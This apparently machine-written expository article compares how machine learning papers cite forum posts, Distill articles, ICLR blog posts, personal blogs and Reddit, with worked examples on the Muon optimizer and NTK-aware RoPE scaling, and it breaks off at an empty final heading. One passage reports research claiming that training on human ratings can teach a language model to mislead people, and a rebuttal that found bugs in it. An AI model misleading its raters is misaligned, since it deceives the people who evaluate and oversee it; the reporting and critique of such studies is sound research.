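# Forum posts compared with other informal sources cited in machine learning

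## Informal sources in machine learning and what a credibility discount would be

Researchers in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, publish mainly at conferences, but they also cite works that no conference or journal has reviewed. These include personal blog posts, research pages on company websites, Reddit discussions, social media threads, and posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers and amateurs discuss how to make AI systems safe. It is an open question whether a post on one of these two forums earns less credit than the same content would elsewhere, such as on a personal blog.

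In peer review, a journal or conference sends a submitted paper to other researchers in the field, who assess it before the editors accept or reject it. Grey literature is written work that appears outside journals, conference proceedings and commercial book publishing. Definitions differ on borderline cases. Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017), in *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*, quote the most widely used one, the Luxembourg definition, which depends on whether a commercial publisher controls the work. Adams, Smart and Huff (2017), in *Shades of Grey*, instead ask whether the work went through academic peer review.

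Preprints are grey literature under both definitions. A preprint is a paper that its authors post on a public server before peer review or without it. The main server for machine learning is arXiv.

### Why preprints are the baseline

Most people who read a machine learning paper read the preprint, which many other fields treat as a provisional version. By 2017 more than 60% of the papers at the field's selective conferences were also on arXiv, compared with 23% at selective conferences across computer science as a whole. Since conferences had accepted these papers, the figure shows that posting is routine, but not that readers treat a paper that never passed review as equal to one that did.

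Conference rules have adapted to the use of preprints. ICLR requires anonymous submissions for its 2027 meeting but does not count an author's related arXiv papers as a breach of anonymity. Authors may cite those papers, but only in the third person.

arXiv does some checking of its own, but not much. *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs* (2025), which mined 278,625 arXiv articles, describes a short moderation process and no peer review. It also points out that the archive holds papers that conferences may have turned down and that went on to collect significant numbers of citations. Lack of review, then, does not by itself keep a work out of reference lists.

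In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that volunteer moderators were facing a surge of review articles that were probably AI-generated, and that the change did not affect ordinary research papers. The change matters for forum writing because much of it argues for a position. An author who has run experiments can still turn a post into a preprint with only the moderators' approval, but one whose post is an extended argument may now need a journal or conference to accept it first.

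Preprints are so common that it makes little sense to group them with blog posts. An informal source here means a cited work that neither passed formal peer review nor appeared as a preprint. The table lists the main kinds and includes Distill as a borderline case.

| Kind of source | Who publishes | Who checks before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | The author | Nobody, unless the author asks someone |
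| Distill | The editors of a web journal for machine learning | Editors and outside reviewers |
| Company post | The company whose staff did the work | The company, by whatever internal procedure it likes |
| Reddit post | Any account holder | Usually nobody; moderators can remove a post and readers vote on it |
| Social media thread | Any account holder | Nobody |
| LessWrong post | Any registered user | Moderators, for a newcomer's first submissions |
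| Alignment Forum post | Members, plus other people whose posts members or administrators select | Nobody for a member's post; members or administrators for everyone else's |

Distill was peer-reviewed, so it is not strictly an informal source. It belongs in the comparison because its articles were web pages that looked far more like blog posts than papers.

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

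Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of his blog posts on rationality, the habits of reasoning that tend to lead to true beliefs and good decisions. AI was part of the site's purpose from early on and is now one of its main subjects.

Anyone may register on LessWrong, but according to the site's guide for new users, moderators read every first post and first comment before it goes live. They usually watch the next few submissions as well. They hold newcomers who write about AI to a particularly high standard because so many arrive wanting to write about it. Rejected submissions go on a public page, without the username, so that others can check the moderators' decisions. After this screening, a user's posts appear without prior review, and readers vote them up or down. Users whose own writing has attracted more upvotes have stronger votes.

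In 2026 LessWrong's moderators added a check that also applies to established users. Text that a language model wrote or substantially revised must go in a labelled block, and software rejects posts that score above a set threshold for AI-written text. According to LessWrong's announcement, the rule exists because readers want to know that a person holds the beliefs a post expresses. The check concerns authorship and does not test whether a post is correct.

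The Alignment Forum is younger and narrower. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. A beta version opened on 10 July 2018 and the official launch followed on 29 October, according to the history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The LessWrong team built and runs the Alignment Forum, and the two sites share code, a database and user accounts. Each new Alignment Forum post automatically appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it.

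Membership of the AI Alignment Forum is hard to get. Its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!* says the forum has 50 to 100 members and warns that working professionally on alignment is not enough to qualify. Members post without review. Other people can submit a post to a queue and should get a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if it is rejected. The post appears on LessWrong either way.

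In the 2021 thread *the alignment forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator compared a member to a curator and added that most people with posts on the site were not members. The administrators have examined each member's record, but nobody has examined members' individual posts, whereas posts by everyone else are selected individually. A reader who finds an Alignment Forum post in a reference list cannot tell from the address whether the post itself was vetted or only its author.

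The researcher who started that thread had applied for membership three times without a reply, and wrote that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the Alignment Forum. This is one person's experience, and the administrators have since made submission simpler. Still, it shows that not every forum lets anybody publish anything.

The Alignment Forum's founders saw their site as an alternative to journals. Their FAQ lists "distributed rating of quality" among the advantages of an online forum and equates it with "peer review", in quotation marks. Conference review differs in that the conference assigns reviewers, who have to read the paper and reach a judgement before publication. Forum readers are self-selected and vote mostly after publication, and a post may never get any readers. A post with few votes might be bad, or it might be long and technical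 and have been posted on a busy day.

### How software engineers grade grey literature

Machine learning has no agreed scale for ranking these sources, but the neighbouring field of software engineering has one. Practitioners there write a great deal outside journals, and people who write literature reviews have had to decide whether and how to use this "grey literature". *Grey Literature in Software Engineering* (Kamei, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) examined 446 review studies from 2011 to 2018 and found that 126 cited grey literature, but only seven of those applied additional criteria to judge its quality.

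The scale began in management research. Adams and colleagues proposed to place grey literature along two dimensions. One is source expertise, or how well a reader can establish the authority of whoever produced the work. The other is outlet control, or how far somebody produces, moderates or edits the content according to explicit and open criteria. Garousi and colleagues adapted the idea for software engineering and attached scores to three tiers of outlet:

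- High outlet control (1 point): books, magazines, theses, government reports and white papers.
- Moderate outlet control (0.5 points): annual reports, news articles, videos, wiki articles and question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.
- Low outlet control (0 points): blogs, emails and tweets.

Peer-reviewed work ranks above all three. The scheme does not include LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and it is not obvious where they would go. Their posts read like blog posts, which would score zero. But the sites also have moderators and voting, much as Stack Overflow does, so one could argue for half a point.

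The tiers rank outlets, not content, as their designers recognised. Garousi and colleagues allow that a source may belong in a different tier from the one its type suggests. Adams and colleagues give the example of tweets from a closed conference of experts, which they would move up to the second or even the first tier.

Outlet type also counts for very little in the final score. Garousi and colleagues tried out a 20-point checklist, which gives outlet type at most one point, on five randomly chosen sources about software testing. A blog post scored 13 overall despite getting 0 for its outlet. A bachelor's thesis got the full point for its outlet but scored 12 overall, since it added nothing new on the question and its relevant section stated no method. The blog post lost most of its points for faults its author could have fixed, such as having no date and no references. Both would have passed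 the threshold of 10 that Garousi and colleagues suggest.

Later reviews confirm that low-tier sources can still be included. Esposito, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Software Architecture*, scored grey sources on a version of the same checklist, rejected any with an average below 0.5, and still included four blog posts. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, graded each source on authority, evidence, objectivity, currency and purpose, with no separate score for outlet type, and kept 101 of 154. They excluded very short items such as tweets, and anything undated or anonymous. The rule against anonymous sources could be hard to apply to LessWrong, where many people write under pseudonyms, because an author who has posted under one pseudonym for ten years is not quite anonymous.

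None of this measures how machine learning researchers behave. They don't fill in a 20-point checklist before citing a source, and a busy author may well judge a source by its outlet alone because that is the quickest thing to see.

### Two discounts

If authors do judge by outlet, an informal source could lose out in two ways. It could lose because it is not a paper. And if it is a forum post, it could lose something more because it is on a forum. The first loss is the general discount and the second is the special discount. Both can be written as ratios:

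**General discount** = P(cited | other informal source, c) ÷ P(cited | paper, c)

**Special discount** = P(cited | forum post, c) ÷ P(cited | other informal source, c)

P(cited | …) is the probability that a researcher whose paper draws on the subject will include the source in the reference list. "Paper" includes preprints, "forum post" means a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and "other informal source" means one published anywhere else. c stands for the factors held constant in the comparison, which are content, quality, topic, author and ease of finding. A ratio below 1 means there is a discount, a ratio of 1 means there is none, and a ratio above 1 means that publishing on one of these forums makes citation more likely.

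The general and special discounts need to be separated. Suppose, hypothetically, that a result has a 20% chance of being cited as a preprint, 8% as a personal blog post and 6% as a LessWrong post. The general discount is 0.08 ÷ 0.20 = 0.4, and the special discount is 0.06 ÷ 0.08 = 0.75. Multiplying them gives 0.3, the ratio between the forum post and the preprint. Someone who compared only those two would see a 70% loss and might attribute all of it to the forum, although a personal blog post would also have lost 60%.

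If informal sources in general are given less credibility than unreviewed preprints, missing peer review cannot be the only reason, because those preprints lack it too. Format, permanence and habit are other possible reasons.

Holding c fixed is the hard part. Forum posts cluster around AI alignment, which most machine learning papers have no reason to mention, so the posts would be rare in reference lists even if everybody trusted them completely. Authors also differ, and a well-known researcher's blog may attract citations because of who wrote it. Ease of finding is even harder to hold fixed, because it depends partly on the outlet. If an academic search engine misses a forum post, the post loses citations without anyone having distrusted it. This disadvantage of publishing on a forum belongs in c because it is not a discount on credibility.

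Citation counts can also hide researchers' doubts about a source. A researcher who has learned something from a forum post but does not fully trust the venue can leave the post out or cite it with a warning, for instance that it has not been peer reviewed. A count of references omits the warning, so the post looks as well trusted as any other source.

The researcher can also cite a later paper that contains the same idea instead of the post. The post then goes uncounted, although the researcher may not have distrusted it. Preferring the reviewed version is common practice. For example, Garousi and colleagues describe a review team that found grey and peer-reviewed documents reporting the same study, and used the peer-reviewed one as the primary source and the grey ones as supplements. If forum authors turn their posts into papers more often than bloggers do, this practice alone would push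 the measured special discount below 1.

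## Distill and the attempt to give web articles journal status

The founders of Distill, a peer-reviewed web journal, hoped that journal status would bring web articles the academic credit that blog posts rarely get. Four years later, its editors no longer believed this would happen.

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, researchers at Google Brain, Google's AI group, formally launched the journal on 20 March 2017, although its first articles date from September 2016. Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, called the journal an independent organisation and named the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind and the research group YC Research as collaborators. Mohamed and King (2017), in DeepMind's own announcement, *Distill*, described the laboratory as an enthusiastic supporter, so the journal started with institutional backing that very few blogs have.

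### A web page registered as a journal

Distill articles were web pages, so they could contain interactive diagrams. One diagram let readers feed samples to a neural network that produces handwriting and watch the network's internal activity change.

The editors gave these pages the formal marks of a journal. Distill had an ISSN, a serial number for periodicals, and each article had a DOI, a registered code that keeps pointing to a work when its web address changes. Google Scholar, an academic search engine, indexed the articles. Writing in *Distill*, Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, expected this to help authors receive academic credit. According to Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians*, the editors published each article as soon as its review ended, then later grouped articles into monthly issues and yearly volumes to suit library systems. The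 first issue is Volume 1, Issue 9, because it appeared in September.

None of these marks shows that anyone reviewed a given article. Distill also assigned DOIs to its own editorials and formatted the suggested reference for its 2021 closing statement as a journal article. Its review process set Distill apart from a blog.

### How Distill reviewed an article

Authors submitted a finished article by putting it in a repository on GitHub, a site that stores files along with the full history of their changes, and then emailing the editors. The author guidelines published by Distill describe three stages:

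1. Editorial review took about one to four weeks. The editors made an initial assessment of whether the submission suited the journal.
2. Peer review took about one to three months. An editor brought in outside reviewers, who judged whether the article advanced discussion in the field, how well it communicated, and whether it reported its results accurately and was open about its weaknesses.
3. Post-publication review had no end date. Any reader could raise a concern as a GitHub issue, a public comment thread attached to the article's repository. If the author did not deal with a serious concern, Distill could display it in the article's margin.

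Review times varied considerably with how quickly authors responded. When Distill published an article, it made the article's repository public, including the reviews, so readers could see what the reviewers had objected to and what the author had changed. Readers of a personal blog normally cannot see this, even if the author asked several experts for comments beforehand.

Not every Distill article was formally peer reviewed. Articles from before the first official policy had only informal review, and Distill could publish commentary and invited pieces without peer review if it marked them clearly.

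In the editors' experience, a Distill article often took its authors more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. Few researchers have the design skills this requires, so the editors, all volunteers, also coached authors. Distill (2018) put the coaching at 20 to 80 hours per article and reported that it had left editors badly overloaded. It had also put them in the awkward position of helping authors with articles they might then have to reject. The journal dropped its coaching policy that year.

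### The case for journal status

Distill's founders started from a complaint about academic credit. In *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, they argued that researchers whose work does not fit into a PDF, such as an interactive visualisation, often get no credit unless they also write a "proxy paper" about it. The extra paper adds work and divides readers' attention. If a journal published the visualisation itself, its authors could list it as a publication like any other.

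The plan could work only if people saw Distill as a place of first publication. The editors therefore rejected anything substantially similar to work formally published elsewhere and were cautious about work that had already appeared informally. They particularly wanted to avoid the impression that a Distill article was the "accompanying blog post" for an arXiv paper.

By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers, which averaged 23 Google Scholar citations each. The editors calculated that this would put Distill in the top 2% of journals in Journal Citation Reports, a commercial ranking, but they admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only high-impact papers. Google Scholar also counts citations from preprints and theses, which tends to give higher numbers and further weakens the comparison. Researchers were still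 willing to cite articles that existed only as web pages, though the average doesn't show whether they would have cited the same articles less on Olah's personal blog.

### How a Distill article looks in a reference list

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) is one of the journal's best-known articles. It examines what each neuron, or small computing unit, responds to in GoogLeNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. The method starts with an image of random noise and calculates how changing the pixels would alter a chosen neuron's activity. It then adjusts the image repeatedly until the neuron responds strongly.

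Without further constraints the result is mostly meaningless high-frequency patterns, so much of the article compares ways of preventing them. The authors also generated several different images for the same neuron. These suggested that one neuron, which had seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, mainly responded to fur texture. Another responded to cats, foxes and cars, which the authors took as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. This was a research contribution that could have gone into a conventional paper with still pictures.

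A Distill article looks like a journal article in bibliographies. BibBase, a site that hosts bibliographies, lists Olah and colleagues as a journal article in volume 2, issue 11 of Distill, with the ISSN and the DOI. The article has no page numbers, so the entry repeats the DOI in the pages field. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, also records it as a journal article, with the DOI but no volume or issue. A blogger's reading notes, *Feature visualization* (2021), give the reference as "Distill 2.11 (2017): e7", with "e7" in place of a page number. None of the three entries shows that the article is an interactive web page.

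The journal format also hides differences between Distill's own articles. *Zoom In* (2020), another well-known article with a DOI, belongs to the Circuits thread, a series of invited short articles and critical commentary that Distill described as an experimental format. Distill articles have no abstracts, so ML Anthology wrote its own summary of *Zoom In*, but its reference for the article has the same form as the one for *Feature Visualization*. Readers who see only the references cannot tell that one of the articles belongs to an invited series.

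### The criticism that Distill was not independent

In 2018 Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, questioned Distill's independence in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing that Anderson had founded. Anderson counted 26 author credits across ten articles. Google employees held 21 of the credits, and people who edited Distill, or soon would, held 12. Some people had several credits, including Olah, who had six. Google also owned the journal's web address.

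Anderson found Distill's use of GitHub for peer review intriguing but thought it tempting to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal". Anderson was not impressed by Distill's ISSN either, calling registration a clerical step that thousands of journals and magazines take.

Distill already barred editors from handling their own papers and appointed an outside researcher as acting editor in such cases. When the editors returned to the subject in 2021, they replied to critics in general without naming Anderson. They pointed out that few people have both the skills and the enthusiasm for this kind of article, and that many of them had naturally become editors. They considered the editors' articles one of the good things about Distill, but had declined to publish several they thought valuable because of how it would look. They argued that if a journal's structure makes useful volunteer work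 look corrupt, the structure may be at fault.

This is a reasonable defence of the articles, but it does not fully answer Anderson. Editors held almost half of the early author credits, which gives an outsider some reason to put less weight on the words "peer reviewed", even with an acting editor in charge. Anderson's count covers only the first ten articles, though, and does not show whether any of them were wrong.

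The same articles on Olah's own blog would not have raised this objection, because nobody expects a blog to be independent of its author. Distill called itself a journal, which invited people to judge it by journal standards.

### Why the editors gave the theory up

On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which later became indefinite. The volunteers were burnt out, and reviews had become slow. The editors also said they no longer believed in the journal's purpose.

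Distill's editors concluded that the main obstacle to more articles of this type was the work and the unusual mix of skills they required, which a journal could not remove. They also no longer thought that publishing in a journal like Distill significantly affected how seriously most institutions took unconventional work. More liberal institutions, they wrote, would take a high-quality article seriously wherever it appeared, while more conservative ones "remain unmoved". They now recommended self-publication for most articles.

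Distill's original theory depended on a third group of institutions, those that would ignore an article on a blog but count the same article in a journal. The editors had in effect concluded that this group was small, but their statement contains no data to support this. They did not survey hiring committees, follow their authors' careers or compare citations of Distill articles with those of similar articles published elsewhere.

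They were also badly placed to see the third group. Google employees wrote most of the early articles, and large laboratories that had publicly backed the journal were unlikely to ignore an article because it was on the web. The people with most to gain from journal status were probably doctoral students and junior academics in departments that count publications, and many of them could not have spared 100 hours for one article. Four years is also a short time to change a conservative institution's habits.

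On the other hand, the editors had spent years on the project and had good reason to want the theory to be true. They knew their authors well and would have heard if Distill articles had been helping people get jobs. But they were also exhausted, and it's easier to close a journal you have come to think unnecessary. Their conclusion is an informed impression from people with mixed motives, so it deserves some weight but not much.

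That conclusion also concerns institutions, which hire and promote people. A researcher choosing what to cite has less at stake than a hiring committee and may care less about the venue, or may copy the easiest reference to find.

If the editors were right, formal status explains little of the general discount on informal sources. Their experience is weaker evidence about any special discount against forum posts, because they were comparing a journal with self-publication. Someone who is indifferent between those two could still distrust a forum because of its reputation.

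The editors did think that the choice of website mattered in another way. When several institutions collaborate on an article and it appears on one participant's blog, readers may assume that the work belongs mainly to that participant. Distill had been a neutral venue. As a substitute, the editors suggested a separate website for each article, such as the one David Ha and a collaborator had made for *World Models* using Distill's free template. *World Models* is weak evidence that self-publication is enough, because Ha and his collaborator also posted it on arXiv, where anyone who preferred a paper could cite it. Much of Olah's own later work appeared instead in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site run by the AI company Anthropic.

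### The ICLR blog post track

ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, added a blog post track to its 2022 meeting with an aim similar to Distill's. The first submissions were due little more than six months after Distill's announcement. In *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues justified the track on the grounds that blog posts are useful for explaining and criticising published research but bring less recognition than papers, so few researchers keep up an active blog. Those who do are often already well established or backed by a large company. The organisers expected "the conference's stamp" to give posts more visibility and credibility.

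This is the theory that Distill's editors had just abandoned, except that it relies on a conference instead of a journal. Bubeck and colleagues thought the difference was important. They believed Distill had stayed within a small part of the community because it had no link to a big conference, but they offered no data either.

They also wanted posts to take much less time to produce, and mentioned Distill's 100 hours as something to avoid. At first they accepted only Markdown, a simple text format that allows images and equations but little interactivity. Even so, the sample post for 2026 uses a page layout named "distill".

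Review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers are not supposed to know each other's identity. Reviewers assess clarity, new insights and any attempts to reproduce or extend earlier experiments. According to ICLR's *A more open process*, authors remove their names and submit the post through a public GitHub page, which automatically builds a working website for reviewers. The organisers ask reviewers not to look at the site's file history, which can reveal who wrote the post. They argue that this is no less blind than reviewing a paper already on arXiv.

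ICLR has loosened its restrictions on blog posts. In 2022 it accepted only posts about papers from its own earlier meetings, and the founding proposal barred authors from writing about their own work or their institution's. By 2024 ICLR let authors discuss their own papers if they declared the conflict of interest and the post was not purely an advertisement. The *Call For Blogposts* for 2026 also invites new perspectives on existing methods, analyses of AI's effects on society, and research ideas that did not work out. It excludes politically motivated posts. When an author declares a conflict, reviewers have to judge whether the post is critical and objective enough.

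Both the track and the conference have grown. ICLR published 22 posts in 2024. For 2025, ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts* reports 48 acceptances from 96 submissions, whereas ICLR's *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025) counts 49 posters from the track. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 58 posters. The table uses the poster counts for 2025 and 2026.

| Year | Blog posts | Accepted papers | Blog posts per 100 accepted papers |
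|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 22 | 2,260 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 49 | 3,704 | 1.3 |
| 2026 | 58 | 5,357 | 1.1 |

About half of the posts submitted for 2025 were accepted, compared with 32% of papers. That need not mean lower standards, since far fewer people submit posts and those who do may be unusually keen.

The posts' standing at the conference is somewhat unclear. Authors can present a poster, as they would for a paper, but the 2025 fact sheet lists the blog posters under affinity events, along with gatherings such as Women in Machine Learning. The 2026 fact sheet lists them separately. The track's 2026 page at ICLR still states that blog posts are less recognised than standard publications. That sentence dates from the founding proposal and the organisers may have just left it in, so it may not show that four years of conference backing had changed little.

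The track shows that a reviewed blog post can carry serious criticism. ICLR (2026) accepted one by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll about an ICLR 2025 paper, which had argued that training a language model on human ratings can unintentionally teach it to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues found major bugs in the paper's code, corrected them for one of the experiments, and then found no evidence for the original claim. Other posts from the same year survey misbehaviour in advanced models and "subliminal learning", another topic in AI safety research. Posts like these would also suit the Alignment Forum, so their authors can choose between a forum post and a reviewed blog post.

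The track could therefore provide the comparison that Distill's editors lacked, because authors can still publish posts that ICLR rejects on a blog or forum. If narrowly accepted posts later received many more citations than narrowly rejected ones, the conference's name would be a likely cause. However, the track had only 96 submissions in 2025, so few posts would be close to the acceptance threshold. Accepted posts are also easier to find because they get a poster and a place on the conference's website.

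## Personal blogs, Reddit posts and social media threads

Posts in ICLR's blog post track carry the conference's name, but most posts by individuals cited in machine learning papers have no such backing. Researchers cite them for explanations, methods, arguments and terms, and some of these uses require much more trust in the author than others.

### Explanations

Citing a post for an explanation requires the least trust, because the post only explains what researchers already accept. Well-known examples include Chris Olah's 2015 post on LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text and other sequences, and Lilian Weng's long surveys of research topics.

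*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023), a paper on extending the length of text that language models can handle, cites a personal blog post for readers who want to know more about kv-caching. The post is C. Chen's *Transformer Inference Arithmetic* (2022). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each new token it needs vectors, called keys and values, from all the earlier tokens. Kv-caching, a standard way to save computation, stores these vectors so that the model doesn't have to compute them again.

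This citation requires little trust in Chen. Programmers already used kv-caching, many readers could have spotted a mistake in the explanation, and none of the paper's experiments depends on the post.

### Muon, an optimizer published on a blog

Citing a post for a method is riskier because the citing paper's results may depend on that method. For example, Keller Jordan and six collaborators published Muon in 2024 as a post on Jordan's website, and companies have since used it to train large language models.

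Muon is an optimizer, a rule for changing a neural network's weights after each batch of training data. The usual optimizer for language models was AdamW, which adjusts the size of the change for each weight separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, describe its update in three steps:

1. Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ. G is the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the model's error. M is the momentum matrix, a running total in which older gradients gradually fade. The constant μ is 0.95.
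2. Oₜ = NewtonSchulz(Mₜ). This step approximately orthogonalises the momentum matrix.
3. Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηOₜ. W is the weight matrix and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the change.

Muon's second step, orthogonalisation, makes it different. Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts along each direction. Orthogonalising M keeps the directions and sets all the singular values to 1, which leaves UVᵀ. In an ordinary update, a few directions tend to dominate. Jordan speculated that some of the weaker directions also matter for learning, and that orthogonalising helps by strengthening them.

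Calculating UVᵀ exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it by Newton-Schulz iteration. It first divides M by its overall size, so that every singular value lies between 0 and 1. It then applies this formula five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315

The formula keeps the directions the same and changes each singular value x to ax + bx³ + cx⁵. For example, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One that starts five times as large, at 0.5, finishes at 0.77, which is less than 10% larger. Neither reaches exactly 1, but Jordan found that values from about 0.7 to 1.3 did not harm training.

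Jordan's evidence came mainly from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Switching from AdamW to Muon in October 2024 made training 35% faster and set a new record. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all using Muon.

Jordan argued that readers did not have to trust the post. AdamW takes less time per step than Muon, so if better settings could make it learn as much per step, anyone could take the record by replacing Muon with AdamW, and several competitors had a reason to try. In Jordan's view, optimizer papers often go wrong by comparing a new method with a badly tuned AdamW. Jordan later gave this as the reason for not writing an arXiv paper, saying that being able to publish good-looking results about an optimizer had nothing to do with whether it worked.

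The contest was good evidence that Muon worked on small models, but not that it would work on large ones. Jordan ended the post by asking whether Muon would scale to more than 20 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and a trillion tokens of text, whether it could run efficiently across a large cluster of chips, and whether it would also help with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model.

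### How later work tested and cited Muon

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, built their paper around Jordan's three questions. They cited the post in the first sentence of their abstract and adopted its coefficients and momentum setting.

Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as researchers trained larger models on more text, and some weights grew too large. They fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The typical size of Muon's update also depended on the shape of the matrix, so they multiplied each update by 0.2 × √(the larger dimension of the matrix). With both changes, Muon needed about 52% of the computation that AdamW did to reach the same performance.

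Moonshot then used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* compares it, early in training, with an otherwise identical model trained with AdamW. The Muon model scored 19.8 on a set of mathematics problems and 37.2 on a coding test, while the AdamW model scored 16.1 and 29.3. The two were almost level on a general knowledge test, and the Muon model was slightly worse on a reasoning test.

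The fine-tuning results were less favourable. Muon helped when Moonshot had also used it for the original training. But when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, Muon did slightly worse than Adam on all four tests.

Other researchers also checked the post's numbers. Jordan had estimated that Muon would add only 0.5% to the computation needed to train Meta's very large Llama 405B model. The estimate multiplies the five Newton-Schulz steps by the model's width and divides by the number of tokens in a batch (5 × 16,384 ÷ 16,000,000). *Dion* (2025) objects that this assumes no two chips repeat the same work, but the distributed version available at the time had to repeat some. Authors who cite a post can publicly check its claims after it appears, much as a reviewer would have done beforehand.

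By 2026 there was also evidence on Jordan's question about scale. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model with 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter model with 1 trillion tokens. Muon consistently matched or beat AdamW. Moonshot had used Muon for Kimi K2, one of its main models, and the developers of GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model, had also adopted it. *Monarch-Muon* (2026) lists NorMuon, a variant derived from the post, in the proceedings of ICML, another of the field's main peer-reviewed conferences.

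Credit for Muon has partly moved from Jordan's post to Moonshot's paper. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) takes its update rule from the paper, by Liu and colleagues. The reason may be the rule itself rather than distrust of blogs, since it includes Moonshot's weight decay and factor of 0.2, neither of which is in Jordan's post. PyTorch, the most widely used machine learning library, includes Muon and refers readers to both sources. It offers Jordan's and Moonshot's ways of adjusting the learning rate and uses Jordan's by default.

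Some papers cite several kinds of source on Muon. *Muon* (2025), a study of how the optimizer combines with two other techniques for language models, lists Jordan's post, Moonshot's paper and an explanatory post about Muon by Jianlin Su. It labels Su's entry "Blog post". Su also co-wrote Moonshot's paper, so an author who cites Su's post is relying on a specialist.

### Arguments are harder to check

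Some posts offer an argument instead of a method. The best known is probably *The Bitter Lesson*, which Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, posted on his personal website in 2019. Sutton argued that general methods that can use growing amounts of computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a problem.

Liu and colleagues cite a post on Franz Louis Cesista's blog in a more technical argument about why Muon's updates make sense. An optimizer can be seen as looking for the change that reduces the error most without exceeding a certain size, and the size of a matrix can be measured in many ways. Muon effectively uses the spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. Liu and colleagues consider this a more reasonable choice than Adam's, since a layer of a network uses its weight matrix to transform vectors, and the space those vectors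 lie in usually has ordinary Euclidean distances. They cite Cesista's post for the point about distances.

Cesista was one of Jordan's co-authors, so the citation does not add independent support for Muon. More importantly, good training results with Muon are not enough to confirm this kind of argument, because Muon could succeed for some other reason.

In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues built a deliberately absurd optimizer, Kaon, which replaces the singular values with random noise, whereas Muon sets them all to 1. Kaon performed as well as Muon. They also tried a family of optimizers based on different ways of measuring a matrix. When they trained GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, the best optimizers in this family used measures that the usual theory does not cover. They concluded that precise geometry hardly matters and that Muon works because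 it makes a good step size easy to choose.

If they are right, the explanation that Liu and colleagues took partly from a blog is wrong or at least incomplete, but the measured gains from Muon still hold. A researcher can confirm a method from a post by running it, but has to judge an argument by its reasoning and may rely more on the author's reputation.

### A formula from Reddit

In June 2023 a Reddit user called bloc97 posted a way to make language models handle longer texts. The post appeared on LocalLLaMA, a discussion board for people who run language models on their own computers. Nobody had reviewed it, and the account name did not identify the author, whereas Jordan posted under a real name and had well-known collaborators.

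The method changes how a model keeps track of word order. Many language models use rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, which split a token's vectors into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle. For the token at position m, pair i rotates by m × θᵢ, where

θᵢ = b^(−2i/d)

Here d is the length of the vector, b is a constant called the base, usually 10,000, and i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. The first pairs rotate quickly and help the model tell neighbouring tokens apart, while the last pairs rotate very slowly and help it with tokens that are far apart.

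A model trained only on texts of up to 2,048 tokens tends to fail on longer ones, because they produce angles that did not occur in training. One solution, position interpolation, makes the limit s times as long by dividing every position by s, which brings all the angles back into the trained range. This also slows down the fast pairs, making neighbouring tokens harder to distinguish.

bloc97 proposed slowing the pairs by different amounts. The method is called NTK-aware scaling, after the neural tangent kernel, a theory that helps explain why networks have trouble learning from inputs that lack fast-changing components. It replaces the base b with a larger one:

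b′ = b × s^(d/(d−2))

For a model with b = 10,000, d = 128 and a limit four times longer, the new base is 10,000 × 4^(128/126), or about 40,900. The fastest pair (i = 0) has a θ of 1 for any base. The θ of the slowest pair (i = 63) becomes exactly four times smaller, as it would under position interpolation. A pair in the middle (i = 32) rotates about half as fast as before.

To use the method, a programmer only has to change one number. The model does not need any further training.

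### Who cited bloc97

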